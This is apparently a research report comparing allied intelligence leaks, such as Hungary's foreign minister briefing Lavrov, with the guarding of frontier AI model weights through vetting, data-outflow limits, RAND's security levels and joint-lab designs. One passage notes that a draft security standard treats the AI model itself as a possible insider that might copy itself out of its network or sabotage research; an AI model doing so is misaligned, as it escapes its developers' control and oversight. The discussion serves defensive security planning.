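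Recordings published over the next two weeks suggest that he made both kinds of call. Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues (2026) released the first set in *Kremlin Hotline* on 31 March for a group of investigative news outlets. On 30 August 2024, the day after a meeting of EU foreign ministers, Szijjártó told Lavrov about Landsbergis's argument there that Hungary and Slovakia were helping to pay for Russia's missiles by buying its oil and gas. Landsbergis confirmed that the exchange took place. Lavrov also asked in the call about the Russian billionaire Alisher Usmanov's sister, who wanted to get off the EU's sanctions list. Szijjártó promised to do his best, and the EU removed her seven months later, after Hungary and Slovakia had threatened to block the renewal of the whole list.

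The second set of recordings, released on 8 April, includes a call from an EU summit on 14 December 2023. Cieśla and colleagues report that Szijjártó left the meeting room during a break and told Lavrov how the talks on Ukraine's membership were going and what Hungary planned to do. In July 2024, Lavrov said Russia was trying to get a document on the terms for Ukraine's accession talks, and Szijjártó offered to send it through Hungary's embassy in Moscow.

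That offer may be among the weakest evidence of a leak, although it sounds like the clearest. A senior EU official was "99 percent" certain that the document was the negotiating framework, which was already public. A Western intelligence official suggested that Lavrov was testing how far Szijjártó would go, while an EU diplomat thought Szijjártó was merely "a useful idiot".

Szijjártó called the release of the recordings a "blatant act of intelligence interference", according to Telex's *Lavrov to Szijjártó* (2026). He also said, The Insider reports, that foreign intelligence services had intercepted his calls and that the recordings proved only that he said the same things on the phone as in public. In effect, he accepted that the recordings were genuine. If an allied service did record the calls, its government could not have used them as evidence in a formal complaint without admitting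 that it was spying on an ally's foreign minister.

No court has ruled on any of this. The claims differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Szijjártó spoke to Lavrov before and after EU meetings | Admitted | His own statements in March 2026 |
| He told Lavrov what a minister had said behind closed doors | Strongly supported | A recording, and confirmation by Landsbergis |
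| He briefed Lavrov while a meeting was still going on | Supported | A recording from December 2023 |
| He offered Lavrov an EU document | Supported, but the document was probably public | A recording from July 2024 |
| He gave Russia classified EU information | Alleged | No public example |
| Hungary passed NATO secrets to Russia | Suspected | Remarks by allied politicians and unnamed officials |

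Several NATO sources doubted that Hungary behaved as badly in the alliance as in the EU. One told Euractiv that Hungary had "always been a lot more responsible" in NATO, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO not surprised by reports Hungary may have leaked confidential information*. Orbán's government had reason to be careful because it relied on NATO for its defence and quarrelled mainly with the EU, over money, migration and the courts.

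### Why Hungary stayed in the room

NATO's members had no procedure for expelling Hungary or suspending its access to secrets. They also could not refuse Szijjártó a clearance, because that decision was Hungary's and ministers may not need one. In the EU, "there is no way to exclude Hungary," a diplomat said in the Kyiv Independent's *Suspected leaks to Moscow rattle EU*, because only formal meetings of all 27 members can make decisions. Sanctions also require unanimity, so the EU needed Hungary's consent to measures it suspected Hungary of reporting to Moscow.

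Originator control and the need-to-know rule still allowed allies to decide what to tell Hungary without accusing anyone. In a recorded call of 30 June 2025, Szijjártó complained to a Russian deputy energy minister that the EU had refused to show him its papers on 2Rivers, a Dubai company that traded in Russian oil. He said officials had told him they saw no clear Hungarian interest in the matter. The EU sanctioned the company three weeks later.

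NATO had a similar reason to leave Hungary out of some planning for Ukraine. In 2024 Hungary agreed not to block the alliance's new mission to co-ordinate aid and training for Ukraine, on condition that it supplied no staff or money. A NATO diplomat told Euractiv that certain plans were not for discussion in front of Hungarian officials, mainly because they concerned work Hungary took no part in. The need-to-know principle would justify withholding such plans even from a trusted ally.

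This method stops working when the suspect has an obvious need to know. Hungary's foreign minister had a vote on every sanctions package and needed to know what the others proposed to cast it sensibly. Other leaders protected themselves by speaking less. Tusk said he took the floor in EU meetings "only when strictly necessary".

### The price of sharing around one member

The most reliable way for an originator to keep a report from one government is to keep it out of channels that every member reads. The NATO official who spoke to Panyi said members put less sensitive intelligence into the central channels because Hungary was among the recipients, so "the consequences are felt by everyone".

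Suspicion of one member can also deprive trusted members of intelligence. Suppose an ally has a report that is worth one point to each of the 30 other members it trusts, and that a leak would do 100 points of damage to the alliance. If the ally thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the one remaining member will leak the report, the expected loss is 10 points and the expected gain is 30, so it shares the report with everyone. If it thinks the chance is 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 40 points and it keeps the report out of the common channel. It may then give the report to ten close partners, for a gain of ten points, while the other 20 trusted members get nothing.

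The members that lose out this way are likely to be small, to belong to few of the closer groups, and to have little intelligence to trade. They may not know that they have missed something. Hungary's own officers suffered too, including those whom other services trusted.

In the EU, diplomats moved sensitive talks into smaller groups. An unnamed official quoted by Politico, a Brussels news organisation, said that "less-than-loyal member states" were the main reason most of the relevant diplomacy now took place in such groups. Ukrainska Pravda's *Politico* (2026) summarises that report and lists some of the groups: France, Germany and Poland; the eight Nordic and Baltic countries; and ten northern European countries. Some groups include Britain or Norway, so EU governments may now share information with a non-member that they withhold from a member.

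It is unclear how much of this is due to Hungary. Daily News Hungary objects that many of these groups are regional or consist of large powers, and would have left Hungary out in any case. Two diplomats told the Kyiv Independent that the groups exist to bring like-minded countries together rather than to bypass particular members. Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave the Nordic and Baltic states plenty to discuss among themselves, and they would probably have met more often even if nobody had suspected Hungary of leaking.

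### An election instead of a sanction

The European Commission called the reports of March 2026 "concerning" and asked Hungary for clarification. The German foreign ministry said it would not tolerate a breach of confidentiality in ministers' talks. Neither went further before Hungarians voted on 12 April, because diplomats feared that a formal response would help Orbán's campaign. One diplomat said that if Orbán won, the EU would have to deal with the problem "in another manner".

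The opposition Tisza party won overwhelmingly, and its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister. Hungarian voters removed the suspected ministers, which the allies could not do. But this was partly luck, because the election fell three weeks after the story broke. If the story had come out a year into a new term, the other governments might have had to sit in meetings with Szijjártó for three more years. Voters also had the economy and corruption to consider, and nobody can say how much the calls to Lavrov mattered to them.

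During the campaign, Magyar called Szijjártó's conduct treason and promised an investigation. On 16 July 2026, he told the news site 444 that, as far as he knew, one had begun (Windisch, *Magyar Péter a Szijjártó-vizsgálatról*, 2026). He declined to give details because the investigation involved secret documents, some of them from the foreign ministry. Kyiv Independent's *Hungary opens investigation into former FM Szijjarto's Russia ties* reports that he promised to publish what the law allowed once there were initial findings. That same week, Szijjártó gave up his seat in parliament to become global head of external affairs at the Chinese carmaker BYD (Europa Press, *Hungría investiga los lazos de su exministro de Exteriores Péter Szijjarto*, 2026).

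No charge or finding appears to have become public since then. The investigators can examine the ministry's papers, which the journalists could not see. But they work under a government led by Szijjártó's political opponents, and the earlier espionage case against Sándor Laborc, the former head of Hungarian counterintelligence, ended in acquittal after years in court. They may also find that the calls were disloyal to Hungary's partners but broke no secrecy law, if the information was never classified.

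### Austria, Montenegro and the United States

In Austria, the allies' distrust centred on the interior ministry. The minister in 2018, Herbert Kickl, belonged to the far-right Freedom Party, which had signed a co-operation agreement with Vladimir Putin's party in 2016. On 28 February 2018, police raided the BVT, the country's domestic intelligence service, and took large amounts of data. Foreign services feared that the seized files included their own reports. A Vienna court later found most of the raid unlawful.

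Austria is not in NATO, and the most important exchanges at stake took place in the Club de Berne, an informal circle of European domestic intelligence services. Its members can leave one service out of a message without any treaty procedure, and some reportedly did this to Vienna. Austria could also regain trust in a way that Hungary could not under Orbán, because Kickl left office in May 2019 and a new service with stricter vetting replaced the BVT in December 2021. Other services could judge the change for themselves and resume sharing gradually.

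The raid also drew attention to the politicians when there was reason to look at the BVT's staff. In March 2024 Austrian police arrested Egisto Ott, a former BVT officer, on suspicion of passing information to Russia. He denied this. His alleged activities had begun before the raid.

Montenegro became a concern because of its 2020 election. The party that had taken the country into NATO in 2017 lost power after three decades in government to a coalition that relied on the Democratic Front, a pro-Russian alliance. In 2019 a court had convicted two of the Front's leaders over an alleged Russian-backed plot to stop the country joining NATO. An appeal court quashed the verdict in 2021, and a retrial ended in acquittal in 2024, when one of the two, Andrija Mandić, was already speaker of parliament.

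Press reports after the change of government said allies had restricted the secrets they sent to Montenegro. NATO does not publish such decisions, so it is hard to tell how far the restrictions went or how long they lasted. Any restrictions would have been awkward for the allies, because Montenegro's voters had freely chosen the new majority, and its governments kept the country in NATO and later joined the EU's sanctions on Russia. Allies that withhold secrets because of who won an election are judging a country by its politicians' opinions rather than by anything it has leaked.

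The United States poses the opposite problem, because its allies depend on it for much of their intelligence. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with American services and now decided case by case. They were worried about human rights and the political use of intelligence, but said working relations remained good. The following month CNN reported that Britain had stopped supplying intelligence on boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean, because it believed American strikes on such boats were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false.

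The main concern in these two cases is how the recipient would use the intelligence. Britain reportedly worried that the United States would act on the information, not that it would tell Russia. Originator control partly covers this, but a European service that withholds too much risks losing American satellite pictures and intercepted messages that it cannot replace. The allies could cut Hungary off with little loss to their own intelligence, but they could not do the same to Washington.

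### Would stronger remedies work?

The EU could classify more of its documents. A diplomat told Politico that there was an argument for this, because classified markings could deter leaks and "make investigations more automatic". Classification would also have deprived Szijjártó of his best defence, which was that ministers discuss no secrets. Ministers often meet with their phones in the room, and their discussions routinely appear in the press.

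The diplomat conceded that markings were not "a silver bullet". A foreign minister would still receive the papers, and his own country's prosecutors would have to enforce the rules against him. The main benefit might come after a change of government, when prosecutors could show that he had disclosed a marked document. Markings would also force 27 governments to negotiate sanctions in secure rooms and give ministers a new reason to withhold information from their parliaments. A narrower rule would do less harm. It could, for example, classify only the lists of people and companies the EU was about to sanction, until it had frozen their assets.

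**Formal suspension.** After hearing the recordings, Landsbergis suggested banning Hungary from all official EU and NATO meetings. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, supported using Article 7 of the EU treaty, which allows the EU to suspend a member's voting rights. The European Parliament had started that procedure against Hungary in 2018 over the rule of law, but it was still at an early stage when Orbán lost power.

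Under Article 7, the EU can suspend a member's rights only if every other member's leader agrees that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Slovakia had worked with Hungary against sanctions on Russia and could have blocked such a finding. Suspending a state's vote would not by itself stop its minister from listening to the debate and calling Moscow afterwards. Article 7 allows the suspension of other rights, but nobody has tested whether these include the right to attend meetings.

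The other NATO members might argue that general treaty law lets them, if they all agree, suspend an agreement with a state that has seriously broken it. They would have to apply this argument to the 1997 agreement on the security of information, because the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention secrets. They would also need evidence they could show one another. Suspension might weaken Hungary's duty to protect the papers it already held.

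Allies could form permanent smaller groups that exclude the distrusted state. Fixed membership would at least let them build proper registries and secure networks, which improvised meetings may lack. But such a group cannot adopt EU sanctions or a NATO defence plan, so its members must eventually bring their proposals to the full EU or NATO membership, including the distrusted state. The group may also outlast the government it was formed to exclude. Hungary changed its leaders in a single day, but a new government has no procedure for applying to join groups that its predecessor may never have known about.

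The certificates and regular surveys that NATO already requires of partners would be a fairer test. Members could accept the same checks, with published grounds for restricting access and a date for reviewing each restriction. A country like Montenegro would then know what it had to fix. Because the member under suspicion would have to agree to the new rule, the allies would need to adopt it when no member expected to be its first target. Inspections would still not reveal what a minister says on the telephone.

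## How do model weights differ from secret documents, and how are they guarded now?

Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, told Moscow by telephone what EU ministers had discussed. He could not have passed on the weights of a frontier AI model that way, because the biggest models have about a trillion or more, and reading a trillion numbers aloud at one a second would take over 30,000 years. Their size makes weights easier to guard than a minister's conversation, but a thief who gets a copy can use it immediately.

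### What a thief gains

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps until the model gives good answers. The finished weights result from all the developer's spending on computing power, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, but to use the weights still needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a US cent for about 750 words.

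A company that runs its own model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy on someone else's computers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

### How weights differ from a secret report

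People can use a model without holding its weights, whereas officials must read a secret report to use it and can then repeat what it says. Users send questions to computers that the developer controls and receive answers, much as armed forces use Galileo's encrypted signal without owning the satellites. According to RAND, most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights. Withholding the weights does not fully protect the model, because someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate it. RAND therefore recommends that developers limit how much each user can ask and block suspicious patterns of questions.

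Weights are also easier to contain than the contents of a report, which spread into summaries, minutes and people's memories. Weights form a single large digital object, so a company can keep a few copies on dedicated machines and know where each one is. A company's research methods are more like the report. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* finds that they are scattered across code, documents and staff expertise, and that some can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

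A thief can use a stolen copy of a model's weights as soon as it is loaded onto enough suitable computers, whereas an enemy who steals a war plan has to understand it, check that it is genuine and decide how to respond. The computing power required is an obstacle to a small criminal gang, but hardly to a large state.

A developer cannot take back stolen weights, just as an ally cannot take back a leaked plan. The developer can train a better model, but the stolen one will keep working as well as it did when it was taken.

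Stolen weights lose their value quickly, however. A report that names a spy can endanger that person for decades, but a model is hardly worth stealing once anyone can download an equally good one. In 2026 the best openly released models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so a developer may need to protect a model for only months or a few years.

Those months could still matter a great deal, because a state that stole a model able to do AI research could use it to improve its own models, and might keep that advantage after the stolen model was out of date. The most tempting target is a new model that its developer has not yet released, so the safeguards have to be in place before training ends.

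### Why size helps the defender

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, or about 12 days at a megabyte a second. A security team could easily miss a 17-minute transfer at night, but it has a good chance of noticing one that runs for 12 days. Developers can therefore protect weights by limiting how fast data may leave the computers that hold them.

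RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its full size. Models often still work fairly well when each weight is stored in half a byte, and in some designs a quarter of the weights may be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. The table applies this assumption to the one-terabyte model.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
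|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The lowest limit is RAND's example for a server on which approved researchers run their own programs. RAND also suggests that up to 50 researchers could each be allowed a gigabyte a month. If all 50 conspired, they would need 20 months to take a terabyte, but two months to take 100 gigabytes.

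These limits don't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. Preventing that requires guards, searches and a ban on personal devices. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about the limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others expected them to fail and to interfere with legitimate work. The limits may stop working altogether if much smaller models become dangerous.

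### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, then described five levels of protection. Each level adds to the measures of the one below it and is meant to stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
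| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Regular training for everyone, with fake phishing emails as a test |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | An insider-threat programme for everyone with internal access; stricter reliability checks for those with direct access to weights |
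| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Nobody works alone with the system; guards and counter-intelligence support for exposed staff |

RAND first addresses disloyal employees at level 3, where it applies something like need-to-know. At most 100 people could run their own programs on the weights through a restricted connection, at most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. For level 4, RAND models its stricter checks on the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also recommends vetting investors, who could press a company to relax its security.

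Screening every six months is far more frequent than NATO requires, since a NATO SECRET clearance can last ten years. The shorter interval fits the evidence that most spies begin spying after they have been cleared. RAND also cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But a company cannot search police or intelligence files as a national security authority can, so its frequent checks may find less.

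The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but not on the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state services. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offered its levels as a guide, not a formal standard, so a company's claim to meet one does not imply that it has passed an official inspection.

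### Can anyone reach level 5?

In 2024 RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It recommended that developers keep weights on networks with no outside connection, except for weights needed to serve users, and maintain eight independent layers of defence.

A non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has since started to turn this outline into detailed rules. It wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of these rules, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips.

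The draft would keep weights in sealed-off parts of an isolated network, each inside a single building. Only tested and digitally signed programs could run there, and the hardware would limit how much data could leave. Larger transfers would require encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might rule out training one model across several distant sites. That would be a serious obstacle for governments that each wanted part of the training done on their own soil.

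For staff, the draft looks much like a private version of a government clearance system. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels:

- Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances.
- Employees at the top two levels are also interviewed, and investigators speak to their referees.
- From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts.
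- Companies repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.
- Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and always in pairs.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. When a company vets people, it may use only sources that the law opens to private employers, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it can vet well enough for level 5 without the government's help. They also treat the AI as a possible insider threat, because a model might try to copy itself out of the network or sabotage research. The draft does not yet contain measures designed specifically for that threat.

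RAND has become more optimistic about protecting trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can use proven technology to build level 5 facilities for running them. These facilities would have fixed software, few outside connections and hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The restrictions make them unsuitable for most commercial services, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. The proposal does not cover training, and in August 2026 RAND was still urging others to begin detailed designs and prototypes. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national effort to reach level 5.

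### What the companies do now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strengthened its protection of model weights in May 2025. Its report *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic has also begun to limit outgoing data and can block traffic that looks like an attempt to copy a model. It expects these limits to eventually become so strict that a thief would be unlikely to finish copying a model before being detected.

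The standard is aimed at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that handle weights. The standard would therefore not cover an insider like Herman Simm, who had routine access to secrets and a good excuse for handling them. Anthropic wrote that it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

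A company can change such a standard whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its safety commitments, had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company has promised to keep at least its 2025 protections for models that pass its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Security can also delay a release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

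Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels. In 2025 it recommended level 2 for models that could help with certain attacks and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are targets, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has met them. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* places leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which means they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined state.

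The same commentary describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach the model Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic released it to only a few organisations. The group reportedly gained use of the model, not a copy of its weights. Anthropic could end that use by closing the access, but this would not have stopped someone who had stolen the weights from running the model.

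### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the equipment that holds them. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

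Companies that sign the code must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, much as a NATO registry tracks COSMIC TOP SECRET papers. They must also encrypt the weights, control and monitor access to them, and have independent reviewers test the defences. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it, but lets companies decide much of what the checks involve. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights the public can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

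The United States has relied more on disclosure and voluntary promises. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will largely determine whether the auditors test protection against theft or mainly review paperwork.

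### The engineer who copied Google's plans

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved documents, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about its AI technology between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he uploaded them to his personal cloud account. During this period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

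Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge threw out the espionage convictions that August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government.

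Ding received a 12-month prison sentence for stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing his remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four other Chinese entities. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's AI progress had anything to do with stolen secrets.

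A limit on outgoing data would probably not have stopped Ding. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to six megabytes, which would take six seconds to send at a megabyte a second. Diagrams would make the files larger, but still far smaller than a terabyte of weights. To catch someone like Ding, a company has to notice what an employee is copying and ask why.

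## What vetting of states and staff would protect weights held in common?

Google could decide by itself whom to hire, which downloads to record and when to lock out Linwei Ding. In a joint AI lab, several governments would have to agree on these decisions. The published proposals for such a lab cover money and votes in detail but leave most questions about vetting open.

### What the proposals offer

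The best-known idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *CERN for AI*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a lab with about 3,000 staff and at most five computing campuses. Most of the research would be fairly open, at level 1 or 2 of RAND's five security levels, while sensitive work would be at level 3 or 4. The lab would restrict which employees could access the weights, periodically test employees' integrity and run a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Governments that wanted the sensitive research would have to meet "stringent cybersecurity thresholds", but the Centre doesn't specify the thresholds or who would check that governments met them.

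*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a plan for governing the lab. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would get only less sensitive research and products that run on the lab's own computers. EU states would found the lab with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, so neither NATO's security rules nor the EU's would bind every founder.

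A partner's access would depend partly on security clearance, but Petropoulos and colleagues do not say who would grant it or whether other members would have to accept it. They mention "wide security clearances" only as a change the lab might need later, if its models became dangerous enough, and suggest agreeing in advance on what would trigger that change. Clearing thousands of people takes a long time, so a lab that waited for the trigger would probably have dangerous weights before its staff were cleared.

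The plan allows stronger discipline of member states than NATO or the EU does. Members could suspend a state's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it, for example for passing technology on without permission. But the plan has weaker control over copies of the weights. The lab would keep the weights to itself only for the most dangerous models. For other models too dangerous to publish, qualified companies could receive the weights in return for funding, and each company would be another place to guard.

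*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses hosting in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought uses Intelsat as its model, which governments founded in the 1960s to own a global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it argues that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, which makes Intelsat a closer match than CERN or the wartime atomic bomb project.

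Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. Each founder's leaders could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

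This would stop any founder, including the United States, from opening a stored copy alone. But computers normally have to decrypt weights to run a model, so a host government that seized a working data centre might take them from there. The shutdown switches would stop the machines but would not destroy a copy that someone had already made.

Forethought chose five of the founders partly because they already share sensitive information. The other four do not belong to that arrangement, and the proposal does not provide for rules on clearing staff, national security authorities or inspections of how members guard secrets. An outside state would lose its good standing by training a very large model without permission or by attacking a member, but not by being careless with secrets.

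Forethought would also encourage China to join as a non-founding member. Such members would receive votes, profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but no part of the weights. Because membership would not show that a state is trusted, the project would need a separate test for each kind of access.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes an arms-control approach. It suggests keeping weights in a few buildings where another party can verify the protections against insiders, and warns that this level of security could take many years to build.

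### Which of NATO's rules carry over?

Each member of a joint lab would still need a national security authority, because only a state can search its own police and intelligence files on an applicant. The lab would also need a security office with more power than the NATO Office of Security, which can criticise a badly run registry but cannot lock anyone out of it. A lab that keeps the weights on its own machines can cancel an account in seconds. Herman Simm headed the national authority that should have caught him, so someone outside the national authorities and the lab's security office should vet the people who run them.

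NATO's grounds for refusing a clearance would need few changes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies check much the same things, including finances, foreign contacts, crime and drug use, and adds behaviour on social media. But some researchers believe that powerful AI should be open to everyone, and one of them might publish the weights on principle, without having debts, foreign contacts or a grudge. Investigators would have to assess whether applicants will follow rules they disagree with, which is harder to check than their finances. The lab should also recheck people with access to the weights every six months, as RAND suggests, instead of at NATO's long intervals.

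NATO requires a certificate from partners before sharing anything with them, but not from its own members. Allies share secrets with a new member document by document, so they can hold back if they see problems. A joint lab could not hold anything back after giving a state a full copy of the weights, so it should certify every state first, including the founders.

Inspections would have to be much more frequent than NATO's. If a model is worth stealing for 12 months after training and inspectors come every 24 months, about half of all models would go uninspected during those 12 months. But the inspectors' job would be easier than checking paper files in a ministry, because they could count the copies of the weights and compare the number with a register every day.

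Originator control is harder to transfer. A NATO paper has one originator, but if members train a model with Japanese chips, Canadian researchers and American electricity, no single state is the originator. The members would have to exercise the originator's rights together, by vote. They should also drop NATO's practice of letting members circulate papers within the alliance without asking the originator. The rule would also have to cover altered copies of the model and other models trained on its answers, because either could do much of what the original does.

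The exemption from vetting for ministers could be dropped. A minister has to read a war plan to decide on it, but doesn't need access to a model's weights to decide how the country should use the model. Voters would lose nothing if the rules kept even the prime minister away from the machines that hold the weights. Ministers would still hear about test results and future plans, and could repeat them on the telephone, as Hungary's foreign minister did with EU talks. They could also order whoever holds their country's part of an encryption key to release it, so a cleared official should hold that part and release it only on a written instruction that the other members can see.

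NATO's members accept one another's clearances so that they don't have to review each other's vetting. A lab would need this shortcut less for its most sensitive posts. If only 20 people could copy the weights, as RAND recommends, a panel from all the member states could interview each of them twice a year, for a total of 40 interviews. The EU's method for its own staff would suit these posts better than NATO's, because under it the home state investigates and the institution then makes its own decision. For people who only send questions to the model, the lab could accept whatever check their government makes.

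### An invented design with three grades

The illustrative design below combines these answers. No government or institute has proposed it, and its numbers are only starting points. A state would have to meet the tests for the grade of access it wants, and each grade includes the requirements of the grades to its left.

| | State uses the model through a service | State sends staff | State hosts weights |
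|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | A security agreement, and a named authority that answers for every account | Outside inspectors certify its national security authority; the lab makes its own check of each person and may refuse | Foreign inspectors approve the site, and hired attackers fail to steal a dummy file from it |
| Recurring check | Constant monitoring for attempts to copy the model through its answers; yearly audit of accounts | Yearly inspection of the authority; a new check of people near the weights every six months | Daily count of copies; resident inspectors from two other members; two mock attacks a year |
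| Ground for suspension | Copying the model, or lending accounts to outsiders | Hiding adverse information about staff, failing an inspection, or reporting a breach more than three days late | An unexplained copy, refusal to admit inspectors, or an attempt to seize the site |
| Vote | The lab's security office can suspend for 30 days; a majority of the other members can extend this | The office can suspend one person at once; two-thirds of the other members can suspend the state | Any three other members can stop the machines for 14 days; a majority of the others can extend this |

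The suspected state would have no vote. In a lab with nine members, a two-thirds majority of the other eight would be six votes, so two friendly governments could not protect the suspected state. A single friendly government can do so under Article 7 of the EU treaty. Three friendly governments could still block the suspension of a state that sends staff to the lab.

A suspension would be easiest to start where weights are at stake, because a theft is permanent while a mistaken suspension loses two weeks of work. Members could misuse this power, for example by stopping a host's machines during a trade dispute. The 14-day limit reduces the damage, and the three states should have to give their reasons in writing. They would also lose the use of the model if the host ran the only copy.

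A host that lost its position could still use the model through the service, unless it had also broken the service's rules. It could ask for a new inspection after 90 days. Hungary's new government had no such route back into the groups that had shut out its predecessor. A newcomer could begin with the service and apply to send staff later, so the lab could learn how the state behaves before the lab had much to lose.

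The operators of the service could cut off a careless user, as with Galileo's encrypted signal. Cutting off a state would not undo what it had already done with the model's answers, such as designing a weapon. The design protects the weights, but the members would need separate rules about how they may use the model.

### Would these rules have stopped A. Q. Khan?

The nearest precedent for states sharing a dangerous technology is Urenco. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned about the centrifuges in the Netherlands and took the designs to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme for its nuclear weapons.

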